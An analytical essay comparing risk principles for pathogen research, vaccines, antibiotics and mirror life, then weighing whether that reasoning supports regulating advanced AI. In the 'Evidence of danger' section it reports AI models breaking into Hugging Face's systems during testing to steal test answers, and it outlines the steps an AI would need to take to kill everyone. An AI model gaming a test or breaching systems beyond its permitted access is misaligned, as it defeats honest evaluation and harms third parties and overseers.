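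Neither study came early enough to speed up the first vaccines, and the volunteers faced some risk. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* followed the first group for a year. The infected volunteers did slightly worse than the others on tests of memory and thinking, although none reported lasting problems. The lack of serious adverse events among 36 people is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as 8%. The many young adults who had already caught the virus provided better evidence that the danger was small.

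Even so, a well-timed trial easily passes the expected-value version. If each of 100 volunteers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the expected loss is a hundredth of a life. If the trial has only a 1% chance of making a vaccine available one day sooner, and that vaccine prevents 1,000 deaths a day, the trial saves ten lives on average. It also passes the external-harm version, as long as the volunteers don't infect anybody else. The British researchers kept their volunteers in single rooms with lowered air pressure for at least two weeks and sent them home only when swabs no longer contained live virus. The trial could not cause ruin, since the virus was already circulating everywhere.

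Yudkowsky and Soares advocate challenge trials, so their position agrees with all three versions. But in *Are you anti-technology?* they say that customers may take risks if they "understand all the relevant dangers", and in March 2021 nobody knew what the virus might do to a volunteer's memory. Their condition must mean that volunteers should know some dangers are unknown, or it would rule out most first trials. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, answer ethical criticism of the first study by citing guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and extensive public consultation. Both are good reasons to trust the process, but nobody could have told volunteers about effects that had not yet been measured.

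The conclusion is different for the trials Kevin Esvelt mentioned to Congress, with viruses that had never infected anyone. Volunteers can accept a risk for themselves but not for their neighbours. Someone who applies the external-harm or ruin version of the principle should therefore support the British trials and oppose the ones Esvelt mentioned.

### Vaccines and tests in a pandemic

When a disease is spreading, a slow regulator can make a catastrophe worse, so critics of the FDA and people who worry about pandemics both want faster regulatory decisions.

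Many people can die when a vaccine arrives late. American officials rushed to develop one against swine flu in 2009, but the virus still infected about 60 million Americans and killed roughly 12,000, according to a Hoover Institution report on biosecurity. If an earlier vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths, the delay led to 6,000 deaths. However, most of that delay came from manufacturing, so a more lenient regulator could not have removed it.

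The stakes were higher with COVID-19, which killed more than 10,000 people a day worldwide in the winter of 2020–21. If a vaccine would have prevented a third of those deaths and factories had enough doses ready, each month of delay led to about 100,000 avoidable deaths. If factories could have supplied only a tenth of the people who needed doses, the number was about 10,000.

A faulty vaccine could also kill on this scale. If five billion people received a vaccine that killed 1 in 10,000 of them, 500,000 would die. Suppose an extra month of testing would reveal such a defect, but 100,000 people would die because of the delay. The extra month would save lives on balance only if the chance of a defect were above 20%. If the delay caused 10,000 deaths, the threshold would be 2%. But a vaccination campaign takes many months, and officials who watch the early results can stop it before most people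 have had a dose. Harm that appears only years later is more worrying, though an extra month of testing would not reveal it.

Tests for infection need less caution, because even a mediocre one can help. Suppose 100 infected people would each infect two others, making 200 new cases. A test that misses 30 of them finds the other 70. If those 70 isolate and infect an average of 0.5 people each, the total falls to 95. Even if false reassurance makes the 30 missed people careless and they infect three people each, the total is 125, which is still below 200.

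The Hoover Institution report lists inaccurate test kits among the failures in the US response to COVID-19. Government laboratories had supplied those kits, so blocking other laboratories' tests did not guarantee accurate ones.

Expected-value reasoning supports fast approval with close monitoring. The external-harm version does too when vaccination is voluntary, because people who can't get a test or vaccine may infect others. The ruin version gives a reason against fast approval only if the product itself could do unrecoverable damage, and in a bad enough pandemic it would give a reason against delay. Scott Alexander's complaint about the blocked tests is consistent with all three, as is Esvelt's support for combining early vaccine trials in a severe pandemic.

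### Antibiotic overuse

A course of antibiotics kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones, which can then spread to people who never took the drug. The WHO attributes about 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to bacterial resistance. No single prescription causes a disaster, and a court could not trace any of these deaths to a particular patient or doctor.

Suppose a country's patients take 200 million courses of antibiotics a year, and the resistance that follows eventually kills 20,000 people. Each course causes an average of one ten-thousandth of a death, a harm of $1,000 if officials value a life at $10 million. A patient with a 5% chance of dying from an infection gains far more than this from a drug that works, while a patient with a cold gains nothing because antibiotics do not affect viruses. The expected-value version therefore supports giving the drug to the first patient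 and refusing it to the second.

Under the external-harm version, everyone would pay $1,000 for a course of antibiotics. This would stop people from taking them for colds, but it would also stop poor people from treating pneumonia. Requiring a prescription separates these uses more fairly, if doctors refuse patients who don't need the drug. But it also means an adult needs a doctor's permission to take a medicine, which is what libertarian critics of drug regulation dislike.

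Antibiotic resistance builds slowly, and people lived without antibiotics until the twentieth century, so losing these drugs would be terrible but not the end of civilisation. The ruin version of the principle therefore has no special rule for them and leaves them to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Somebody who opposed all medical restrictions except those that prevent ruin would have to oppose restrictions on antibiotics, even though resistance causes more than a million deaths a year.

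It is unclear whether the FDA's critics accept limits on antibiotics. Alexander's star system would leave prescribing to doctors, so it could include such limits. Maxwell Tabarrok's plan concerns proof that drugs work, not how often people should take them. Yudkowsky and Soares applaud London's use of coal although it killed bystanders, which suggests that they would weigh the lives antibiotics save against the lives lost to resistance. That comparison favours limits on wasteful use. Limits on farm use should be easiest for a libertarian to accept, because farmers give antibiotics to many healthy animals and no patient's freedom is at stake.

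Faster approval of new antibiotics would help too, but it would not solve the problem. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't quickly become resistant to it, and a company earns little from a drug that doctors rarely use.

### Drug-resistance research on tuberculosis

The 2026 US policy lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen resistant to treatment. About half of the 40 projects still on hold concern tuberculosis. According to Huxiu, scientists don't usually expect the tuberculosis bacterium to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it.

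Slow spread is a strong reason to exempt this research. Suppose each infected person infects two others. If that takes three days, roughly as with influenza, one case leads to more than 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, about a month later. If it takes a year, the tenth round comes after ten years, and health officials have time to find and isolate infected people.

Treatability is a weaker reason, because an experiment on drug resistance might make the disease untreatable. Treatment Action Group answers that the bacterium already resists many drugs in nature and that the suspended studies are meant to overcome this resistance. That is a good argument for letting those studies resume, but it would not cover an experiment that made the bacterium resistant to a drug that still works everywhere.

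Treatment Action Group also cites an outbreak in Missouri and Kansas in early 2025, which strained local governments, to show why the research matters. But an official could cite the same outbreak to argue that tuberculosis meets the policy's test of "significant negative societal consequences".

*Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) suggests how reviewers could apply that test, which first appeared in the 2025 order. Once a project matches a listed outcome, reviewers would assume that containment might fail and ask whether the consequences would be acceptable given the expected benefits. This avoids much of the argument over accident rates that divided Ron Fouchier and his critics. An escaped altered influenza virus might cause a pandemic, while an escaped tuberculosis strain would probably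 cause a slow outbreak of a kind health departments already know how to handle.

A rough calculation also supports the research. Suppose 20 laboratories each have the 0.2% yearly infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used and, very pessimistically, that every infection leads to 100 deaths. The expected loss is four lives a year. Tuberculosis killed about 1.1 million people in 2025, according to *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on WHO figures. If a treatment would prevent a tenth of those deaths, bringing it forward by a year would save 110,000 lives. The research is worth the risk if each year of it has more than about a 1 in 27,500 chance of bringing the treatment forward by a year.

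The external-harm version is surprisingly harsh here. Under the same pessimistic assumption, insurance at $10 million a life would cost each laboratory $2 million a year, more than many research grants. If an infection led to one death on average, the cost would be $20,000. Under this version, a laboratory would have to pay for the harm it might do to strangers but could not charge the strangers it might save. A funder could pay the premium because of those benefits, but it would then be using the expected-value version.

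Most specialists who want limits on dangerous viruses would apparently exempt this work. Esvelt's proposed controls cover only viruses that could cause a pandemic. Huxiu reports that Lipsitch fears the policy's vague wording will obstruct low-risk studies. An effective altruist's claim that governments should simply ban gain-of-function research is harder to defend, because a literal ban would stop some tuberculosis studies, and none of the three versions of the principle clearly supports stopping them.

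### Mirror life

Scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). In 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror organisms could cause lethal infections, and few scientists now defend making one. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists disagree about how much of the research leading up to a mirror organism should stop. Mirror-image molecules might lead to better medicines and, unlike bacteria, cannot reproduce. Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict research towards mirror organisms, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). Others think a ban would be premature. No government has yet passed a law against the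 research, Huxiu reports.

Suppose a mirror bacterium, once made, had a 1% chance of escaping and killing a billion people. The expected loss would be 10 million lives. Even with a 90% chance that the scientists' whole argument was wrong, the expected loss would still be a million. It is hard to think of a benefit that would justify this, particularly since chemists can make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

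Suppose a project on mirror molecules raises the chance that somebody eventually makes the bacterium by 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is 100 lives, and one good medicine could save more. Expected value therefore supports a ban on making the bacterium, but not necessarily on work with mirror molecules.

The external-harm version also forbids the organism, since nobody could pay for the damage. It gives poor guidance on the chemistry, because a chemist's molecules hurt no one unless somebody else later builds a mirror cell. The ruin version, taken literally, forbids both, because each step towards the organism makes ruin slightly more likely. Someone who considers only credible routes to disaster can allow the chemistry, but must then decide where a credible route begins, and scientists disagree about that.

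A pause would do relatively little harm because it would only postpone benefits that are decades away. A rule may also be easier to agree on before companies and careers depend on the research. But restriction can leave a country unprepared. The Hoover Institution report warns that a United States that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology will lose its lead, and it lists mirror bacteria among the unfamiliar threats a country might then face. This risk is a good reason to study detection and treatment, which researchers can begin without making a mirror organism.

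Effective altruists' support for preventing anyone from gaining the ability to create mirror life is consistent with all three versions of the principle. Their view of the earlier chemistry would be better evidence of which version they hold.

### Self-spreading vaccines

A self-spreading vaccine is a live virus, meant to be harmless, that passes from one individual to another and immunises each one it infects. Researchers have proposed such vaccines mainly for wild animals, to stop diseases before they reach people. Suppose each recipient passes the vaccine on to *r* others on average. If *r* is below 1, the spread dies out, and the number of individuals that each dose immunises is

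1 / (1 − *r*)

That is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the vaccine can keep spreading until it runs out of hosts. So the most efficient vaccines are also the closest to being uncontrollable, and a small mutation might raise *r* above 1.

The oral polio vaccine has some of the same properties, because its weakened virus can pass from a vaccinated child to other people. This usually protects them, but in places with low vaccination rates the virus has occasionally regained the power to paralyse and caused outbreaks. The vaccine did much to reduce polio cases by more than 99% after 1988, so expected value strongly supports using it in those places. The external-harm version, read strictly, would stop its use or require payment to everyone exposed, because those people never agreed to receive a live virus. Hardly anyone who admires vaccines would accept that conclusion.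 The ruin version would allow the vaccine, since health workers can end the outbreaks with more vaccination.

An engineered vaccine that spread freely would pose a much more credible risk of serious harm than genetically modified crops do, because a virus can evolve to cause disease in the animals or people it infects. Rationalists who defend those crops argue that spread alone is not ruin, and they should say the same of the vaccine, but they should also recognize this added risk. Releasing the vaccine would also affect countries that had never approved it.

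Esvelt helped write a 2021 warning about the safety and security of such vaccines. He also helped develop the idea of gene drives, which spread chosen genes quickly through a wild population, so he is hardly an opponent of biotechnology. His warning fits the tail-risk principle, which predicts caution about a medical product when it can reach people who have not consented to it.

### The verdicts compared

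"Allow" in the ruin column means only that the case poses no credible threat of an unrecoverable loss, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies.

| Case | Expected value | External harm | Ruin | Stated positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge trial with a circulating virus | Allow | Allow, with isolation | Allow | Agreement: Yudkowsky and Soares, 1Day Sooner |
| Fast approval of pandemic vaccines and tests | Allow, with monitoring | Allow if voluntary | Allow | Agreement: Alexander, Esvelt |
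| Antibiotic overuse | Limit | Limit or charge | Allow | Unclear |
| Drug-resistance research on tuberculosis | Allow most of it | Allow only if insured | Allow | Esvelt's proposal agrees; calls for a total ban conflict |
| Making a mirror organism | Stop | Stop | Stop | Agreement: Esvelt, Coefficient Giving |
| Chemistry with mirror molecules | Depends on the project | Allow | Stop, if taken literally | Unsettled |
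| Oral polio vaccine | Allow where polio is common | Stop or compensate | Allow | Unclear |
| Freely spreading engineered vaccine | Depends on the disease | Stop | Stop if serious harm is credible | Esvelt urges caution |

Expected value fits the stated positions best, but partly because people can choose numbers that support those positions. It is least helpful for mirror organisms, where nobody can measure the probability, so the verdict depends on a guess. The ruin version handles that case better but offers no guidance about antibiotics or slow vaccines. The external-harm version explains why a patient's consent matters and why antibiotics need limits. It fails on the oral polio vaccine and tuberculosis research because it gives too little weight to the strangers who benefit.

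A mixed rule that weighs ordinary harms against benefits, but gives special weight to credible, irreversible disasters, matches the clear positions better than any single version. But most of the clear positions concern cases where the three versions agree, so they can't show which rule people follow. Antibiotics would be a better test, because overuse can spread resistant bacteria to people who never took the drugs. A critic of the FDA who wanted antibiotics sold without a prescription would need to explain why the risk of bystander deaths justifies restricting laboratory research but not pharmacy sales.

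## Does the pathogen case support restricting AI?

Someone who accepts limits on dangerous virus experiments can use them to argue for limits on AI:

1. Governments are right to restrict the most dangerous pathogen research.
2. They are right because that research has certain features (call them F).
3. Advanced AI also has F.
4. So governments would be right to restrict advanced AI.

The argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the first premise, such as a virologist who shares Ron Fouchier's view of the accident risk. For everyone else, its strength depends on what F includes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) suggested some candidates in its comments on US rules for enhancing potential pandemic pathogens. Such work could harm any American, although Americans had not consented to the risk and most had never heard of it. A pathogen could also cross borders, which gives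 people elsewhere a legitimate interest in the rules. Finally, the work was only a "narrow and limited segment" of research.

| Feature | Dangerous influenza experiments | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome would kill huge numbers of people | Yes | Yes, possibly everyone |
| Those people have not agreed to the risk | Yes | Yes |
| The harm would cross borders | Yes | Yes |
| The people responsible could not pay for it | Yes | Yes |
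| Past accidents show how a disaster could start | Yes | Only in part |
| The work is a small part of its field | Yes | No |
| Governments can stop much of it by withholding grants | Yes | No |

If F includes being a small part of the field, AI lacks F and the third premise is false. If F leaves this out, the second premise is harder to believe, since limits on virology seem reasonable partly because they sacrifice so little. A more careful version of the argument would require a greater danger to justify a restriction that sacrifices more. The analogy can't show that AI is dangerous enough, because facts about influenza aren't evidence that an AI disaster is likely.

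The last row matters especially to libertarians. The US government has restricted virologists mainly by withholding funding. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so restricting them would require a kind of law that Congress has not passed even for privately funded virology.

### Evidence of danger

Viruses have escaped from laboratories and killed people, whereas the case for extinction by AI rests on inference. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this objection using base rates, meaning how often something has happened before. Insurers set prices from base rates, and the post argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should likewise start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero. It adds that forecasts may be reasonable one or even five years ahead, but are almost useless for policy beyond that.

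Dismissing a risk because its base rate is zero would also mean dismissing a pandemic that killed everyone, or a mirror bacterium. Every new technology starts without an accident record, and nobody could have observed human extinction. But supporters of limits on virology can make their case without extinction, because a pandemic that killed ten million people would be bad enough, and several have happened. Supporters of limits on AI have no comparable record, so they have to look for smaller failures that could be early steps towards a large one.

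One such failure came to light in July 2026. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected the breach, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

For an AI to kill everyone, it would have to do something its makers did not intend, act against people outside the company, prevent anyone from stopping it, and gain the means to kill on a vast scale. The July incident is evidence about the first two steps, and OpenAI's slowness suggests that a developer may not notice them. The incident is mildly reassuring about the third step, since an ordinary company stopped the intrusion by itself, and it is no evidence about the fourth. Researchers who estimate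 the risk of a laboratory pandemic can at least measure how often workers become infected, but nobody has a comparable measurement for most of the steps an AI would have to take.

The available numbers are therefore personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was "not clearly on track to". The same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. So there is now strong evidence that AI is becoming very capable, but still only indirect evidence that a very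 capable AI would kill people.

A 10% chance of killing eight billion people within a decade averages 80 million expected deaths a year. If the 14 bird flu laboratories that Lynn Klotz counted all matched his higher estimate, they would cause about 122,000 expected deaths a year. Hubinger's 10% estimate could be 600 times too high and the expected deaths from AI would still be greater. Someone who opposes the bird flu research on expected-value grounds therefore can't dismiss AI just because the estimates are rough. But while Klotz's estimate could be wrong by a large factor, Hubinger's is even less certain and could be wrong by almost any factor.

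Many other insiders are worried, though not all of them give a numerical estimate of the risk. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. This is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it. Insiders know the technology best, but people who fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

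One argument on LessWrong is that libertarians' support for AI regulation is also evidence. When people who oppose regulation almost everywhere ask for it here, their reason probably has something to do with AI. This is good evidence that they are sincere but poor evidence that they are right, because only those with high estimates of the risk will ask. If 100 libertarians studied AI and their estimates varied widely, ten might ask for a ban even if the average estimate was low. A fair count would also include the libertarians who, like Maxwell Tabarrok, know the arguments and remain opposed.

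### What a halt would cost

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts bans on research if they are narrow or temporary. He thinks a ban on engineering more dangerous pathogens qualifies, because the risks are large and obvious and biology can advance without those experiments. He also thinks excessive caution has delayed lifesaving treatments and stopped useful clinical trials, so he holds versions of the first two positions, on drug regulation and gain-of-function research.

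Crawford does not extend them to a halt on AI. *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, asks people who love technology to admit that AI has risks and then solve them, as engineers did with seat belts. But he fears that an agency demanding proof of safety before it approves anything could do to AI what regulators did to nuclear power. In his Asterisk dialogue, he supports thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards. He opposes licences for AI chips or for training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and a worldwide system for tracking them.

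*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, takes the objection further by comparing a pause on AI to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labour, it may raise economic growth tenfold or more and drive most other inventions. People who say they support all technology except AI would then be withholding support from nearly all of it.

That comparison fits a ban on using AI better than a ban on building more capable models. One commenter expected growth to rise above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, because companies would still be adapting existing models to robots and other uses. The post's author replied that most plans for a pause would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need. But even a very costly pause could be worthwhile if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction, and one of Crawford's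 readers argued for this reason that "narrow or temporary" is too strict a condition for such a danger.

Under Tabarrok's post on AI regulation, Matthew Barnett suggested a way to measure the trade-off. About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would end all death as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then cost 0.7% of the people now alive, so the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Extending the sum to other delays gives roughly these figures:

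| Delay | Cut in extinction risk needed | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.17 points | 2% | 17% |
| One year | 0.7 points | 7% | 70% |
| Ten years | 7 points | 70% | Impossible |

If advanced AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a delay of any given length would need to reduce the risk by only a tenth as much to be justified, and a ten-year halt could be worthwhile even if the risk were 1%. The required reduction is also smaller for anyone who counts future generations. It is larger if AI would greatly improve people's lives as well as lengthen them.

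Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that a one-year pause would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year one if it began when AI was about to match human abilities in general. He thought it would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett, who estimated the total risk at not much above 10%, doubted that any policy could do so much, though he thought a pause might meet the 0.7-point threshold. On Kokotajlo's guess, the first year of a pause would bring as much benefit as the next nine combined, which favours a short pause at the right moment over an indefinite halt.

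The 2026 proposals would impose very different burdens. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a slowdown agreement with China. If talks failed and China raced ahead, he would restart development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would use a verified slowdown to spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

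Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In his essay, Amodei calls instead for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Members of Congress have also introduced bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require less. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, an early version would have made companies publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have created an emergency power to shut systems down.

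| AI proposal | Closest equivalent for viruses or drugs |
|---|---|
| Pause development and negotiate with China | A ban on dangerous gain-of-function research that also covered private and foreign laboratories |
| Assess risks, wait between generations, block risky training | Review of potentially dangerous experiments before and during the work |
| Approve each advanced model before release | FDA approval of a new drug |
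| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Canada's compulsory reports of laboratory accidents |

A critic of the FDA should find the MONITOR Act the most awkward of these. They could say that a drug mostly endangers its users while an AI might endanger everyone, but the officials deciding on approval would still have the same incentives to delay as those at the FDA. Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

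A virus ban can list the results it forbids. AI is harder to regulate this way because people use the same model for many purposes. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators can't test a model in advance for every task, tool and setting, since some of the tools won't exist yet. It recommends continuous checks on how AI behaves in use. Those checks work for harms that start small, but they come too late if a single failure could be irreversible. The people most worried about superintelligence therefore have a reason to prefer a broad halt, although it would require giving up far more than the virus ban does.

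### Whether governments would make things worse

Maxwell Tabarrok accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that AI companies put the world at risk. He denies that this is a reason to involve governments, because they neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, compete with each other for weapons, and protect well-organised groups. Governments raced to build nuclear bombs while regulating civilian nuclear power until it stagnated. He expects them to similarly restrict useful AI while developing AI for war, policing and propaganda.

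Tabarrok thinks good intentions don't prevent this. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, including one that requires environmental reviews of federal projects. According to Tabarrok, that law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, so it obstructs the clean energy its supporters want. People can also use warnings about AI for other purposes. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

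Kokotajlo replied that supporters of AI regulation already know all this. Regulation often goes badly, he said, but they have to try because doing nothing is even more dangerous, much as surgeons operate on a patient who will probably die without treatment. He does not want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their most advanced systems can do and why they believe those systems will behave as intended. This rule would give officials little power to block anything, so it could do less harm than a licensing agency but would also do less to stop a reckless company.

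Another reader objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do think ahead, because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A retiring farmer, for example, has a reason not to ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But an AI company that caused a catastrophe would lose only the value of the company, even if the harm to others were much greater.

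Some people who fear AI share Tabarrok's doubts. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo thought the rules favored by people who put the risk above 80% might themselves cause a catastrophe, through totalitarian government or officials who were worse than companies at alignment. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might therefore think the world would be safer without those rules. If the rules halved a 10% risk but added a 6% risk of permanent tyranny, they would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk were 80%, halving it would far outweigh the added 6%.

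Narrow rules reduce these dangers, but they need competent officials to write and update them. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed with the economist John Cochrane that governments would probably regulate AI badly, and therefore preferred an international pause, which requires less technical skill. Kokotajlo saw a similar advantage in a simple pause, which would be harder for companies to shape in their favor. So the rule that is easiest to run would also have the largest downsides, which fits poorly with the usual libertarian advice to keep rules narrow.

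The early FRONTIER bill had some of the faults Tabarrok predicts. Zvi objected that one Commerce Department official would control enforcement. If that official had no interest in enforcing the rules, nobody else could, because the bill would also have permanently overridden state laws. According to Transformer, the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. As a compromise, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest in *Radical Optionality* that the government avoid heavy regulation now while building its ability to regulate well later. This approach suits people who expect clear warnings before a disaster.

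Tabarrok's argument applies to pathogens too. Governments have built biological weapons, and the US rules on virology have delayed low-risk studies of tuberculosis. Anyone who accepts those rules despite their faults can't reject AI rules merely because governments have bad incentives. They can argue that stopping grants is easier and less dangerous than controlling private companies, but that argument wouldn't justify a law against private virology either.

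### Dean Ball's position

People can take biological danger seriously without wanting to halt AI. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports strong biosecurity and opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". During five months at the White House, he was the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

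Ball does make one exception. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he supports rules against misusing AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack on hospitals, banks and power plants. He argues that national defence is one of the state's basic duties and that companies have too little incentive to prevent disasters they could never pay for. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, could pay for only 16% of it. He also expects the security services to seize control of powerful AI unless the law limits their role first. He would therefore put private institutions between the state and the AI companies.

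Much of this is the external-harm version of the tail-risk principle, and Ball applies it to AI as well as to biology. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether an AI would turn on people by itself. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that this was unlikely though not impossible. He said conquest has large downsides, so an AI that wanted power would probably do better by creating economic value, as successful businesses do. In a reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional, he added that alignment had made more progress than many researchers would have expected ten years earlier.

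Neither reason is conclusive. A business needs customers and workers, but an AI that could do all the work might not. Alignment also has to keep up with capability, which advanced very fast in 2026. Still, Ball's disagreement is about the facts. He could fully accept the analogy and conclude only that governments should restrict the misuse of AI.

He also thinks early rules can lock a country into a bad system. He says governments should act in advance only against threats they understand well, such as the risk that quantum computers could break today's encryption, and he places biosecurity in roughly the same group. The future design of AI is much less certain, and a system that kept learning after its release might need quite different rules from one that didn't.

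He has changed his mind at least once, partly in response to new evidence, as someone who applies a principle about risk should. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that *Reason* attacked, and a year later he supported a milder successor, SB 53. He gave several reasons, including changes to the legislation and the release of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned through problems before answering. After seeing that model, he concluded that dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than he had thought.

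### AI that designs biology

AI could help someone design or make a dangerous organism. In that case the danger from AI is the danger of a pandemic, so no analogy between AI and pathogens is needed. In June 2026 scientists, AI executives and DNA manufacturers signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that Ball's foundation helped to organise. They called on legislators to make synthesis screening compulsory. They said AI could now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory work, but called the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed".

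The signatories disagree about much else. They include Kevin Esvelt and Dario Amodei, but also Ball, Crawford, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The letter states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The economist Alex Tabarrok also signed, although his blog is one of the best-known sources of the complaint that the FDA is too strict. By signing, Tabarrok accepted a legal burden on private companies to prevent a rare disaster, as the tail-risk principle predicts.

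Screening relies partly on lists of known dangerous sequences. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that these lists may miss new sequences designed with AI. It says designing such sequences was well beyond the best systems at the time, but perhaps closer than it seemed. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors, similar to Ball's private institutions, check the biological safeguards in the most advanced AI models. The government would only set the results the safeguards must achieve.

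The US policy on gain-of-function research exempts most computational work, although the White House's AI Action Plan had warned that AI could create new ways to make harmful pathogens, as Nextgov notes. A supporter of the virus ban who worries about published knowledge has good reason to want limits on some biological AI tools, even if they don't fear superintelligence. Those limits could be narrow, because a tool for designing viruses has far fewer uses than a general model.

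### A ban as practice for AI

Some people may support a ban on gain-of-function research mainly as practice for banning dangerous AI. In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a LessWrong commenter described hearing vague plans to seek a worldwide ban for this purpose. Campaigners might learn what works, or at least what doesn't. A failed attempt would also do less damage than a clumsy campaign against AI, which could turn the AI industry hostile or make AI safety the cause of one political party.

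The commenter thought biological risk was "way less likely to kill everyone than AI", and that the practice for AI might therefore be worth more than ordinary biosecurity work. This is close to what critics suspect, because the ban would be useful even if it hardly reduced the risk from viruses. But the commenter also reported that the biosecurity specialists who had considered a ban did not mainly see it as practice for AI, and that some leading ones thought there were easier ways to make the world safer. If the movement had taken up pathogens as practice for AI, its specialists would presumably have made the ban a priority.

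Other evidence suggests that the case for restricting pathogen research came before the case for restricting AI and does not depend on it. A 2022 paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued on biological grounds for a treaty against identifying pandemic viruses. Marc Lipsitch's campaign against the bird flu experiments began years before most politicians had heard of superintelligence, and effective altruists have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on biosecurity.

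People who worry about AI have long looked openly to biology for lessons. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compared AI safety with the 1975 conference at which biologists, having voluntarily paused some experiments, agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Grace worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Studying a precedent is different from inventing a concern in order to create one. Still, a campaigner who wanted the virus ban only as practice would be a misleading ally for a virologist, who might agree to a compromise on safety and then find that the campaigner wanted the ban itself.

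If bird flu experiments cause thousands of expected deaths a year, governments should restrict them even if the people campaigning for a ban have a bad motive. The motive matters more when outsiders have to trust the campaigners' risk estimates, because people who want a precedent for restricting AI have a reason to exaggerate the danger from viruses.

### The older taunt

For years, pessimists on LessWrong taunted anyone who hoped governments would stop dangerous AI by pointing out that the world had not even banned gain-of-function research. Few people profit from making viruses more dangerous, and COVID-19 had just shown everyone what a pandemic could do. Stopping AI, by contrast, would mean giving up enormous profits and perhaps a military advantage.

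Optimists replied that one case proves little, and that the US government already treated AI differently, having imposed costly controls to keep advanced chips from China and done nothing comparable in virology. They also suggested that officials may find powerful AI more threatening to the state than a pandemic, because governments often gain power during pandemics. But a government that sees AI as a source of power might try to build it faster, as Maxwell Tabarrok fears.

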